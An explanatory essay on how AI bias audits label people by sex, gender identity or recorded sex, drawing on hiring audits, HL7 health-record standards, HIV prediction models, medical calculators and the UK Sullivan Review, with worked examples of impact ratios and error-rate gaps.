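# Sex, gender identity and the demographic labels used in AI bias audits

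## What a bias audit compares, and what "sex" can mean in its data

A bias audit compares an AI system's decisions or errors across groups of people, very often women and men. Auditors run these tests on systems that screen job applicants, estimate patients' risk of disease or describe photographs. They need a demographic label that assigns each person to a group. The label usually comes from a column headed "sex" or "gender" that someone else filled in for another purpose. Researchers in medical informatics, who study how hospitals store and exchange data, argue that such a column mixes several things that may not match: the sex registered at birth, the sex on legal documents, the person's own sense of gender, and traits of the body. Should auditors of deployed AI systems distinguish between these?

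The answer matters to job applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. The study covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, scored them all based on how applicants played a set of online games. Recruiters were unlikely to look at an application if a pymetrics model did not recommend the applicant.

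In medicine, the label can also be part of the calculation. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, give the example of CHA2DS2-VASc, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score uses sex as an input and can influence whether a patient gets anticoagulant drugs. If a clinic records sex in one sense and the score's developers meant another, some transgender and non-binary patients may get the wrong score. An auditor who took labels from the same field would misclassify those patients in the same way and could easily miss the error.

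### From decisions to a ratio

The auditor fixes an outcome to compare, such as an invitation to interview or a correct diagnosis, then finds a label for each person, computes a rate for each group and sets the rates side by side. Take an invented employer with 200 applicants:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced by the system | 39 | 49 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 40 |
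| Able to do the job, but rejected | 10 | 4 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system advances, which here is 39% for women and 49% for men. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.39 / 0.49, or 0.796. The error-rate gap is the difference between how often the system is wrong about one group and how often it is wrong about another. Among people able to do the job, the system rejected 25% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap of 15 percentage points.

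US regulators compare the impact ratio with a threshold known as the "four-fifths rule". According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, looks for a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference in selection rates. The significance test divides that difference by √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), where p is the selection rate of the two groups together and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. The difference is significant if the result is at least 1.96 in absolute value. The invented employer's ratio is just below 0.8, but its test result is only 1.42, so 200 applicants are too few to establish adverse impact. The threshold has less standing outside the United States. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), an audit of Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, uses it only for illustration.

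An impact ratio can be calculated from only the system's decisions and the labels. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) defends New York City's choice of this measure for its audit law on the ground that nobody has to know which decisions were right. The same paper warns that equal ratios do not show that a system judged anyone's qualifications accurately. An error-rate gap comes closer to measuring that accuracy, but the auditor must know which rejected candidates could have done the job, and this is hard to find out in hiring. Jobindex, for example, does not know whether the candidates its recruiters contact are ever hired.

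Researchers who work with public test data can compute both selection-rate and error-based measures. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports the difference between selection rates, the impact ratio, and equal opportunity difference, an error-based measure that compares how often each group's qualified members are selected. On Adult, a widely used dataset of US census records, the audited system had an impact ratio of 0.078 by sex, meaning it selected one sex at about a thirteenth of the rate of the other.

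The result also depends on which decisions the auditor pools. Across all pymetrics positions, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. By analogy, they explain that if a vendor recommended only men for doctors' posts and only women for nurses' posts, the pooled rates for men and women could still match.

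The impact ratio also depends on the labels. If one of the 49 people labelled as men whom the invented employer advanced is a transgender woman, and the audit counts her as a woman, the women's rate becomes 40 out of 101 and the men's 48 out of 99. The impact ratio rises from 0.796 to 0.817 and crosses the threshold, though the system's decisions are unchanged. In a pool of thousands, one label moves the ratio far less, so the effect depends on how many labels change and how the system treated those people.

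### Six things that one column can hold

An invented patient, Robin, illustrates the differences. A midwife registered Robin as female at birth. Robin identifies as non-binary, has taken testosterone for years, and has a driving licence marked X. The software at Robin's hospital has no X option, so a clerk entered U for "unknown".

| Term | What it refers to | Robin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex characteristics | Bodily traits such as chromosomes, gonads, anatomy and hormone levels | XX chromosomes, a uterus, testosterone in the male range |
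| Sex assigned at birth | The sex registered for a newborn, usually from visible anatomy | Female |
| Legal sex | The sex on official documents | X |
| Recorded sex | Whatever stands in a database's sex or gender field | U |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else | Non-binary |
| Gender presentation | The appearance, voice, name and pronouns from which others infer a person's gender | Strangers see a man |

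An auditor who labels by sex assigned at birth counts Robin among the women, while one who works from photographs counts Robin among the men. One who relies on the hospital's field probably drops Robin from the analysis, and one who uses gender identity needs a third group for Robin.

Robin is transgender because Robin's gender identity differs from the sex assigned at birth. A person whose gender identity matches that sex is cisgender. Robin is not intersex, because intersex people are born with sex characteristics that do not all fit the usual male or female pattern, while Robin's mix of sex characteristics came from treatment. Many intersex people are cisgender men or women.

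Most writers use "biological sex" to mean sex characteristics, which include several traits, but lawmakers sometimes choose just one. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, an act on electronic health records, defines biological sex as the trait that determines whether an organism produces male or female gametes (sperm or eggs). Some writers dislike the word "assigned" in "sex assigned at birth" and prefer "sex" or "sex recorded at birth". Albert and Delano (2022) point out in *Sex Trouble* that many transgender people have different legal sexes in different contexts, such as on a passport and a birth certificate.

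HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, accepts only a person's own report as the source for their gender identity. It proposes a separate entry for the body, the "sex parameter for clinical use", which clinicians set for a particular purpose from evidence such as hormone tests or a list of the patient's organs. A patient can have several of these entries at once. Robin, for example, might need the male reference range for one blood test and the female setting for a scan.

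Gender presentation is the only one of the six that a stranger can observe without asking or examining the person. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images, therefore calls its labels "perceived gender" and says they do not establish a person's identity or sex.

### Who fills in the column, and who may change it

A hospital's entry for sex may come from a document the patient brought, an older computer system, or the patient's own answer at the desk. The rules for collecting it have varied so much by time and place that HL7 wants each recorded value to include its source, issuer and date. Even a field headed "sex assigned at birth" may not match the birth certificate, because staff have collected it in different ways. The US federal office for health information technology renamed its data element "Sex (Assigned at Birth)" to "Sex" because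 it found that people used it for several different concepts.

The codes used to record sex also vary. Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020), in *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records*, reviewed the published descriptions of Canadian health databases and found 21 different sets of permitted values for "sex" and 22 for "gender". The letter U stood for "unknown" in some, "undifferentiated" in others and "undetermined" in others. Depending on the database, Robin's U could therefore be a medical finding or just mean that a clerk didn't know what to enter.

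Developers still build tools from these entries. Deb and colleagues screened 821 calculators on MDCalc, a website that doctors use for risk scores and similar tools, and found 84 that take sex or gender as an input. Of the 70 whose founding studies explicitly addressed sex or gender, 55 drew the data from health records and only 13 from people's own answers. Deb and colleagues also classified 16 of the 84 tools as confusing sex with gender, but they counted 15 of those only because the tools offer "male" and "female" as the options under the heading "gender", which may just be loose wording.

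Whether a patient can change the entry depends on local rules. Albert and Delano write that before hospitals had a field for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed their recorded sex to get respectful treatment. In Texas, according to the Texas Medical Association's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, clinics and other bodies covered by the law may now amend the sex that a practitioner recorded at birth only to correct a clerical error or when the patient has a diagnosed disorder of sexual development. The law allows a separate gender identity field, but any algorithm in the record that helps with treatment decisions must include the sex recorded at birth. An auditor who pools Texas records with records from a place where patients may amend the entry combines two different variables under one heading.

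Employers' data has other gaps. Applicants to pymetrics positions reported their own gender if they were asked. Of these applicants, 28% are recorded as male, 19% as female and 0.07% as "other", and the field is empty for 52%. At Jobindex, job seekers supplied some of the gender labels and the rest were inferred, yet Kaya and Bogers describe the attribute they measure as gender identity. The inferred labels are guesses about identity that will be right for most people.

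### How many people the distinction concerns

It will be right for most people because their labels agree. The Williams Institute's *How Many Adults and Youth Identify as Transgender in the United States?* (2025) estimates from federal health surveys and statistical modelling that 0.8% of US adults identify as transgender, and 1.0% of people aged 13 and over. About a third of those adults are trans women, a third trans men and a third non-binary. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification Holds at 9% in U.S.*, based on more than 13,000 telephone interviews in 2025, implies about 1.1% of adults. Official figures from Australia and New Zealand are similar. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates and characteristics of LGBTI+ populations in Australia* (2024) gives an experimental estimate of 0.9% of people aged 16 and over. Stats NZ's *LGBTIQ+ population of Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) gives 0.7%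 of adults, from the 2023 census.

The share of people who are transgender falls steeply with age. The Williams Institute estimates it at 3.3% among those aged 13 to 17, 2.72% at ages 18 to 24, 0.42% at ages 35 to 64 and 0.26% from 65 up. An auditor of a graduate recruitment tool can therefore expect roughly ten times as many transgender people per thousand as an auditor of a tool for elderly patients. The groups are still small. The average pymetrics position that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew 2,404 applications, and 0.8% of that is about 19. American figures may also become harder to update, because the Williams Institute's *Impact Report 2026* (2026) reports that more than 360 questions on sexual orientation and gender identity have disappeared from federal data collections since January 2025.

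Estimates of the intersex share differ by a factor of almost a hundred, mostly because people count different conditions. *Population figures* (2013), a review by the Australian intersex organisation InterAction, last revised in 2025, reprints the table behind the best-known figure, 1.7% of live births. Late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder of the adrenal glands, accounts for 1.5 of the table's total of 1.728 per 100 births. In *How common is intersex?* (2002), Sax objects that most clinicians do not regard that condition as intersex, nor Klinefelter and Turner syndromes, in which people have an unusual number of sex chromosomes. Sax limits the term to people whose chromosomes do not match their bodily sex, or whose bodies cannot be classified as male or female, and estimates their share at 0.018%.

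Removing late-onset adrenal hyperplasia, the chromosomal conditions and vaginal agenesis (being born without a vagina) from the same table gives Sax's figure of 0.018 per 100 births. That dispute is therefore almost entirely about how to define "intersex". The political scientist Carrie Hull disputed the counting itself, putting late-onset adrenal hyperplasia at 0.1 per 100 births and the total at 0.37. Some writers, including Albert and Delano, give a range that runs up to 4%, but InterAction traces that figure to the discredited sexologist John Money, and there is little reason to use it.

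Surveys instead measure how many people know they have such a variation. The figure was 0.3% in the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimates and 0.4% in New Zealand's census. In Australia another 0.7% answered "don't know", and doctors have often kept these diagnoses from their patients. InterAction recommends quoting a range from 0.3% to 1.7%. The wider definition may be more useful for auditing a laboratory tool, since a hormonal condition can put a patient outside the normal range whether or not anyone calls it intersex.

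### Five answers

People who have considered which label an audit should use disagree, and their positions come down to five:

- Auditors should separate the labels and state which one each comparison uses.
- Auditors should use sex as the standard category.
- Auditors should use the category that the governing law names.
- Auditors should choose the label by what the system responds to, which may be a face, a first name, a hormone level or a letter in a database.
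- Auditors should avoid assigning such labels to people.

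## The case for separating the labels

The argument for separating the labels comes mainly from medicine, where a patient's recorded sex can decide which tests they get. Some transgender patients change their recorded sex to match their gender. According to Lau and colleagues, record software then often rejects orders for pregnancy tests or prostate cancer screening because its rules require a different recorded sex. Prostate screening should depend on whether the patient has a prostate, which the sex field does not record.

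Albert and Delano argue that machine learning researchers repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Because hospitals almost always fill in the sex column, researchers like to use it, and they treat it as self-explanatory, like age. Albert and Delano think it is more like family history, which is of little use to a doctor without a record of which relative had which disease.

### Three errors

One of the three errors Albert and Delano name is sex confusion, the failure to work out what "sex" means in a particular dataset. One of their examples is a model by Lundberg and colleagues that predicts when a patient's blood oxygen will fall during surgery. Albert and Delano think well of this model because clinicians vetted it and can see which features drive a prediction. But its developers took sex from the health record without fully examining what the entry meant. Some medical tests have different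 normal ranges for men and women, and a model that chose the range from that entry could be wrong about a whole group of patients without any clinician noticing. Lundberg's model does not seem to do this, but Albert and Delano could check only because the model is open to inspection.

Sometimes nobody can tell afterwards whether a label recorded sex or gender. *Transgender identity in young people and adults recorded in UK primary care* uses a database of British general practice records with a "gender" variable coded male or female. The researchers could not determine whether the code meant sex assigned at birth or current gender, because patients can ask their practice to change it at any time. A patient who does so gets a new NHS number and a new registration.

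Sex obsession is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the most relevant variable for almost any question. Pelletier and colleagues wanted to measure gender, as distinct from sex, in people who had developed acute coronary disease early in life, but they built their composite score to predict the patients' sex. A trait therefore counted as feminine to the extent that it was associated with being female. Albert and Delano object that this assumes everyone in the study was cisgender and not intersex. Gender scores also varied widely among both male and female patients.

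Sex/gender slippage means using the two words as if they were interchangeable. Walsh and colleagues (2017) reported that "gender" helped predict suicide attempts among patients at Vanderbilt's hospitals. Vanderbilt began collecting gender identity only in 2017, so the variable was almost certainly recorded sex. The difference matters because transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, and comparing M records with F records cannot reveal it.

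Albert and Delano's perspective piece uses chosen examples, so it does not show how often these errors change a finding. They report that none of the papers they found that applied machine learning to health records explained how the sex data was collected or what it meant. Delano explains in Swarthmore College's *Maggie Delano on the Trouble with Sex and Machine Learning* that slippage is the easiest error to spot because it shows in a paper's wording. If researchers do not explain how they used sex, a reader can't know whether they were confused about it.

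### The HIV model

Albert and Delano's fullest example concerns pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, medicine that reduces the risk of HIV infection. Doctors often don't know which patients to offer it to, so Marcus and colleagues (2019) built a model to find them from health records at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research describes how they started with 81 variables and kept the 44 most relevant. The resulting tool classed 2.2% of patients as being at high or very high risk of infection within three years. Male sex was one of its six most predictive features. These are the results for the patients who did go on to get an HIV diagnosis during the study:

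| Recorded sex | New diagnoses | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 69 | 32 | 46.4% |
| Female | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 83 | 32 | 38.6% |

Kaiser Permanente's account reports the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, for "men" and "women", although the model used the sex entry in the record. Albert and Delano point out that it is unclear which bodies or experiences that entry corresponds to. Two transgender women with the same medical history and the same risk can get different scores if one is recorded as M and the other as F. Marcus and colleagues suggested that a prediction model for females might describe transgender women best, but any transgender woman with an M in her record would be scored as male.

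Marcus and colleagues reported too few new diagnoses among transgender patients to assess the model's sensitivity by gender identity. Albert and Delano's charitable reading is that too few of the diagnosed patients had anything entered in the gender identity field. Either way, Marcus and colleagues could not check how the model performed for transgender patients, whom Albert and Delano describe as overrepresented among the people such models are meant to help.

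Other HIV models have similar problems. Ridgway and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their model used gender, but the data recorded "sex", and their table of patients' sexes lists males, females and a single "transgender female". Krakower and colleagues used records from Fenway Health, a Boston provider that specializes in LGBTQ care, and their model had no binary sex variable. Albert and Delano prefer that model, though they could not tell which of its 168 variables the predictions depended on.

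It is less clear that poor labels caused the model to miss all 14 women. Kaiser Permanente says that other tools also struggle to identify women at risk. *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction model for women* describes a later model, built for women alone with far more cases. It used data on 1,458 women with a new diagnosis and 33,155 women without one, from a repository of records and insurance claims in the southeastern United States. The model found 83% of the cases at a setting that flagged 20% of the women, and 42% at a stricter setting that flagged 5%. Eleven of its 20 most influential features described social conditions. The better results seem to be due mostly to more cases and different predictors, and the developers achieved them without separating sex from gender.

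Recorded sex may matter even more when each sex has its own model, because it determines which model scores the patient. In *Estimating Unmet Need for PrEP in France Using National Claims Data and Machine Learning*, Tassi, Inchboard and colleagues (2026) trained sex-specific models on a French insurance database that covers 99% of the population. HIV prediction has also moved from research into clinics. In *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*, Romero, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) evaluated a model in routine clinical work.

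### From a model's input to an audit's groups

An auditor of the Kaiser Permanente model would probably sort patients by the same column that the model uses. Without knowing what that column means, nobody can tell which groups the audit compared. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. An audit that reports equal error rates for "women" and "men" may have compared people by birth registration, by identity, or by a mixture that differs between clinics. Clair Kronk, a researcher in medical informatics, makes the same point about medical trials in Backman (2021), *Addressing gender identity biases in electronic health record systems*: "We can't do clinical trials if we're not setting up groups correctly."

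Albert and Delano go further, concluding that poor records, slippage in the literature and overreliance on sex make it "nigh on impossible" to draw conclusions about bias within models. The claim is persuasive when read in context, at the end of a passage about whether models give sex too much or too little weight as a cause. Ancochea and colleagues, for example, compared the treatment of male and female COVID-19 patients in Spain, apparently using recorded sex. They explained the differences partly by ovarian hormones and partly by women's larger share of caring duties. A single column in the data cannot separate the biological explanation from the social one.

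That claim is too strong for audits in general. The Kaiser Permanente figures are grouped by a column of uncertain meaning, but they still support a conclusion. The model missed all 14 cases among females, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 6,000 if it detected cases as often among females as among males. Mislabelled patients could not easily explain the gap either. If some patients recorded as male were transgender women, moving them to the women's group would close the gap only if they included at least nine of the 32 the model flagged. Moving just those nine would make the sensitivity 9 out of 23 for women and 23 out of 60 for men. Nine is unlikely, because Marcus and colleagues found too few diagnoses among transgender patients to analyze, but blank identity fields make it impossible to rule out.

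Albert and Delano seem to accept that such conclusions are possible, since they treat the model's failure among females as a finding and advise researchers to test for differences in performance whenever they can. Their case is much stronger for people whose labels don't match. A system might handle 10,000 patients, 80 of them transgender, and be wrong about 5% of the cisgender patients and 50% of the transgender ones. Its overall error rate would be 5.4%. An audit by recorded sex would probably find two groups with error rates close to that and pass the system, even though it is wrong about half of the transgender patients. The audit would need a second label to expose the problem, however carefully it used the first.

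### Mismatched labels in medical calculators

Deb and colleagues add a count to Albert and Delano's examples. Of the 84 MDCalc calculators that ask for sex or gender, 83 offer "male" and "female" as the options. Deb and colleagues decided in advance that a tool conflates sex with gender if it asks for "gender" and offers male or female, or asks for "sex" and offers man or woman. By this definition, 16 tools conflated the two.

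That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 15 tools with the label "gender" failed only because they offered male and female as options. The sixteenth tool asked for "sex" and was the only one of the 84 to offer man and woman. Many people use "female" for a gender as well as a sex, and so do some of the leading proposals for better records. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, and HL7 have both proposed gender questions or categories that include "female" and "male" as answers, as Baker, Compton and colleagues (2022) show in *Will clinical standards not be part of the choir?*. Deb's rule would count both proposals as conflation.

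Deb and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether a wrong entry changes a tool's output, a doctor's decision or a patient's health. They rated 28 of the 84 tools as having high potential impact, but this rating measures how much a tool matters in practice, not how often it goes wrong.

They argue that defining the terms clearly is "not a semantic exercise", because an algorithm's validity depends on what its inputs mean. One of the 15 mismatched tools, the Denver HIV Risk Score, asks for gender and offers male or female. A doctor treating a transgender woman could reasonably choose either, and checking the founding study would not help because it used the same wording. The website for CHA2DS2-VASc, the stroke score, asks for "sex", while the founding study called the variable "gender". If two doctors enter different answers for the same patient, at least one answer may be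 wrong, and no one will be able to tell from the score. This ambiguity can hide errors, but evidence is still needed that they occur.

The better evidence in the study is that most of the founding studies took sex or gender from health records, which are an uncertain source. The patients in those records were presumably nearly all cisgender. A score's adjustment for "female" therefore estimates an average difference between mostly cisgender women and men, and only new data can show whether it holds for a transgender woman who takes oestrogen. Deb and colleagues accept that adding options to a calculator may not make it more accurate if the original study included too few people in the new categories.

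Developers can sometimes remove the variable instead. The European Society of Cardiology dropped sex from the stroke score in its 2024 guidelines, reasoning that being female mainly modifies other risks and does not predict stroke independently. Clinics that use the revised score no longer have to decide which sex to enter, but auditors still need labels to check whether it works equally well for women and men.

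### What to record instead

The easiest remedy is to describe the data. Albert and Delano ask researchers to state where the sex variable came from, who filled it in, whether the rules changed during collection, and what remains unknown. An audit could do this in two sentences: "Female means an F in the registration system. Clerks copied it from insurance cards until 2021 and have asked patients since." Albert and Delano also advise researchers to consult people who work with the records every day, because staff use fields in unexpected ways. Some hospitals keep pronouns, or even phone numbers, in the field for a patient's preferred name.

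Better labels require new questions. Kronk, Everhart and colleagues (2022), a group Backman describes as 17 transgender authors, reviewed the options for hospitals in *Transgender data collection in the electronic health record*. They recommend the two-step question, which asks for sex assigned at birth and current gender identity separately. *White paper from a CTSA workshop series on special and underserved populations* gives one common wording, which asks what sex the person was assigned on their original birth certificate and then how they describe themselves now. A researcher combines the answers, so someone who answers "male" and then "female" counts as a transgender woman, whether or not she uses that term for herself.

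A single question identifies transgender people less reliably, even when "transgender" is an option. Baker and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of transgender respondents who were offered that option, or a variant of it, chose "male" or "female". *Patient Perspectives on Gender Identity Data Collection in Electronic Health Records* also reports that two separate questions identify transgender patients more reliably. The options themselves are still in dispute. The National Academies' version includes "transgender" but not "non-binary", while Baker and colleagues want "non-binary" and would leave out "transgender" in clinics, because it is not an alternative to being male or female.

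The two-step question lets an auditor decide how to group people after collecting the data. With the same answers, the auditor can compare results by sex assigned at birth or by gender identity, and can examine results for transgender people separately if there are enough of them. If the first two comparisons agree, the choice between them made no difference to that audit.

The two answers give little information about a person's body. Robin, the invented patient from earlier, would answer "female" and "non-binary", and so would a non-binary person who had never taken testosterone. Albert and Delano therefore want records to include hormone status and an organ inventory, a list of the organs a patient has. With an inventory, the software rule that rejects a prostate screening could check for a prostate instead of an M. Both additions would also help with cisgender patients. An inventory would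 show that a woman no longer has a uterus, and hormone status would distinguish women before and after the menopause, who have very different oestrogen levels but the same F in their records.

Kronk and colleagues are more cautious about this kind of information. Backman reports that they see benefits in organ inventories and in karyotyping, which examines a patient's chromosomes, but note that neither is always medically necessary and call for more research on using them ethically. An employer has no legitimate reason to ask applicants for an organ inventory, so this remedy is appropriate only in medical audits.

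HL7's model is meant to limit how much a clinician has to know. *Gender harmony* (McClure, Macumber and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's "sex for clinical use", now called the "sex parameter for clinical use", with an example from medical imaging, where the standard has a single mandatory field for the patient's sex. Scanner software uses that field in nuclear medicine calculations and to estimate radiation dose. If staff change the value to suit a scan, other systems that use the field for administration can become inconsistent. Under HL7's model, the clinician attaches a value to the scan and leaves the patient's other entries alone. The permitted values include one for cases that are not simply male or female, with a comment to explain. Baker and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who wants to see both the male and the female normal ranges for a patient who has just begun hormone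 treatment.

This parameter cannot replace the label in an ordinary audit because it usually belongs to a test or procedure, and one patient can have several. An auditor of a blood-test tool could group results by the value the clinician chose, but that would test the tool against the clinician's judgment. Baker and colleagues also concede that the parameter may represent organ size in one setting and hormone levels in another. Their general rule, drawn from HL7 and the National Academies, is that one of these measures should not be used as a proxy for another.

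Some hospitals already record several of these labels. TechTarget reports that Geisinger, a health system in rural Pennsylvania, added four items to its records: gender identity, birth sex, a history of steps taken in transition, and an organ inventory. "Birth sex" is still ambiguous there, because TechTarget describes it as documenting anatomical or physiological characteristics, some of which may have changed since birth.

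Albert and Delano would match the effort to the stakes, asking least of a study that only looks back at old data, more of a tool whose output a clinician can adjust, and most of an algorithm that makes the final decision alone. Audits also depend on how often hospitals fill in the new fields and what patients choose to put in them. *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection* describes a patient, "Doe", whose record gives male for legal sex, sex assigned at birth and gender identity. Doe's clinical notes mention surgery and hormones from another provider, so the researchers concluded that Doe had transitioned medically. They still counted Doe as cisgender, which seems to be how Doe wanted the clinic to see him. An audit of how a system treats transgender patients would leave Doe out, and an auditor who searched the notes to put him back in would be overriding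 that choice.

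## The case for auditing by sex

People who want sex to be the standard category see Doe's record as an example of lost data, because an analyst who sorts patients by the record's field for sex assigned at birth will probably put Doe in the wrong group. Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, argues that British public bodies have lost a lot of information like this over the past decade. Her team examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and data policies for the *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (2025), which the UK's science minister had commissioned.

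The review concerns official statistics and research, but most of its reasoning applies to audits because an auditor needs the same kind of column. Sullivan recommends one default question, "What is your sex?", with the answers "Female" and "Male" and a note that it means sex at birth. Sullivan also recommends that organisations with a use for gender identity data ask about it separately and never merge the two. By "sex" Sullivan means biological sex, but a data collector learns it from a person's answer or a birth record, so the column would be nearly identical to one for sex assigned at birth.

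### The statistical arguments

Sex predicts many outcomes that researchers study. According to the Social Research Institute's full text of the review, for example, men commit more crime and died of Covid-19 at higher rates, while women are more prone to osteoporosis and report more depression and anxiety. Some effects of sex are social and begin before a person has a gender identity. In China and India, a preference for sons has led parents to abort female fetuses.

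In *A big ask*, Sullivan (2023) also denies that sex is just a stand-in for a list of bodily traits. Sullivan is criticising Thornton and colleagues, a group of statisticians whose guidance includes *Best Practices for Collecting Gender and Sex Data* (2021), and says they would rather ask "Do you have ovaries?" than ask for a person's sex. But about 30% of American women have had a hysterectomy by the age of 60, and not having a uterus means something different for them than for a man. Many respondents would also find such questions confusing or dehumanising.

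This is a good argument for including a male/female comparison in every audit. It is a weaker argument for using birth sex instead of gender identity in that comparison, because the two labels agree for about 99 people in 100 and would predict most outcomes almost equally well. Sullivan writes that there is no evidence that identity matters more than sex across the subjects social and health scientists study. That may be true, but only data with both variables could settle it, as the review itself points out.

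Group size is a stronger argument. If half the applicants to an average pymetrics position were women and the system advanced half of them, the women's selection rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. For the 19 or so transgender applicants, the margin would be about 22 points, so an auditor could detect only a very large disparity.

Mistaken answers also distort the data more for a small group. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people whether the gender they identify with is the same as their sex registered at birth. The University of Oxford's *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity* describes a paper by the sociologist Michael Biggs, who argues that the question confused many people and led them to declare a difference by mistake. If 0.5% of a population is transgender and 0.3% of everyone else ticks the wrong box, more than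 a third of the people counted as transgender are counted in error. The same error rate on a male/female question would barely change either group.

An auditor who compares this year's error rates with those of 2012 also needs the column to have kept its meaning. Sullivan's team classified over 500 British surveys by what they asked:

| Period | Sex | Sex, labelled "gender" | Identity, labelled "gender" | Gender identity |
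| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–1999 | 46 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000–2009 | 46 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 35 | 31 | 2 | 0 |
| 2015–2019 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 3 |
| 2020 onward | 12 | 11 | 29 | 18 |

The two identity columns contain 2 of the 68 surveys from 2010–2014 and 47 of the 70 since 2020, so anyone tracking "gender" across those years would be comparing different things. Sullivan thinks legal sex is no better, because legislatures can redefine it and countries already define it differently.

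The last statistical argument is that mixing gender identity into the sex field can hide disparities that affect women. *A negligible effect* (2020), by Murray Blackburn Mackenzie, a group of policy analysts who later worked on the review, quotes a letter from 80 British social scientists to the census authorities. The social scientists expected the distortion to be worst in subgroups, and noted that 1 in 50 male prisoners in England and Wales identify as transgender.

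In a hypothetical prison system, 950 prisoners are male by sex and 50 are female, and a risk tool rates 40% of the males and 10% of the females as dangerous. If 19 of the males (1 in 50) are recorded as women, and the tool rates eight of them as dangerous, the figure for recorded women rises to 13 out of 69, or 19%. The gap between recorded men and women is then 21 points instead of 30, though the tool has not changed.

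In most audits the effect would be far smaller. On the Williams Institute's US estimates, if the women's column included every trans woman, about one in 190 people in it would be trans. Sorting the invented prisoners by birth sex could also hide errors, because even if the tool misjudged all 19 trans women, the men's error rate would rise by at most two points.

### "Assigned", "recorded" and "at conception"

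Sullivan advises against the phrase "sex assigned at birth", calling it "inaccurate and misleading". The review argues that a person's sex is determined at conception, usually observed in the womb or at birth, and merely recorded on a certificate. "Assigned" suggests that somebody chose the label. Sullivan accepts that officials very occasionally record an infant's sex wrongly, but does not think this makes sex itself a label.

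The phrase "sex assigned at birth" has one advantage in data work, which is that it refers to an event that produces a record a database can store. Sullivan makes a related distinction in question design between the target, biological sex, and a possible indicator of it, such as a birth certificate, and notes that errors arise where the two differ. "Sex recorded at birth" would keep that distinction without implying that anyone made a choice. The groups contain the same people under either phrase, so an auditor does not need to settle the dispute over wording.

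The US government's definition of sex is further from anything recorded in a database. *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (Executive Order 14168), which President Trump signed in January 2025, defines sex as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person belonging, "at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell". An embryo produces no reproductive cells at conception, so someone must infer the classification from later evidence, and a form will still record whichever box the applicant ticks.

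The order also tells federal agencies to list only male or female on forms that require a person's sex, and not to request gender identity. It has since affected American standards for health records. The order differs from the position of Sullivan, who wants organisations to collect data on transgender identities as well as sex. An agency that followed the order could compare men with women but could not check how its systems treat transgender people.

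### The political arguments

The order contains almost no statistical argument. Its statement of purpose is about women's shelters, workplace showers and "the validity of the entire American system". It states that policy based on truth is critical to scientific inquiry, but gives no example of anyone being misled by a data column that combined sex and gender identity. Whether or not a reader accepts the order's claims, they don't settle which label an audit should use.

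Sullivan's writing contains both kinds of argument, sometimes on the same page. *A big ask* attributes changes in data collection to "a larger political project aimed at the erasure of sex categories", and the review suggests an inquiry into activism within the civil service. Critics make similar charges against the review. The Trans Safety Network (2025) notes that the minister announced it as a response to "the slow creep of wokeism" in science. In TransActual's *Statement on the Sullivan Review*, the Edinburgh researcher Kevin Guyan calls the review a hangover from the previous government's campaign on that theme.

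The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) reports researchers' warning that the review's recommendations could make public institutions' research worse and threaten transgender people's rights. Times Higher Education's *Trans research 'at risk' if data collection guidance adopted* (2026) describes their paper as the first peer-reviewed academic response. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review* (2025), a minister said only that the government was considering the findings.

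### What a male/female comparison found

Researchers had often used the Indian Liver Patient Dataset to build models that detect liver disease from blood tests. They reported accuracies above 70%, but had not focused on whether the models worked equally well for each sex. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four types of model from the dataset's 583 records, 142 of them women's. They trained each on 70% of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Then they added artificial records of women until the sexes were equal in number, and tried again. The table gives the share of cases missed among women minus the share missed among men, in percentage points:

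| Model | Original data | Sex-balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Naïve Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

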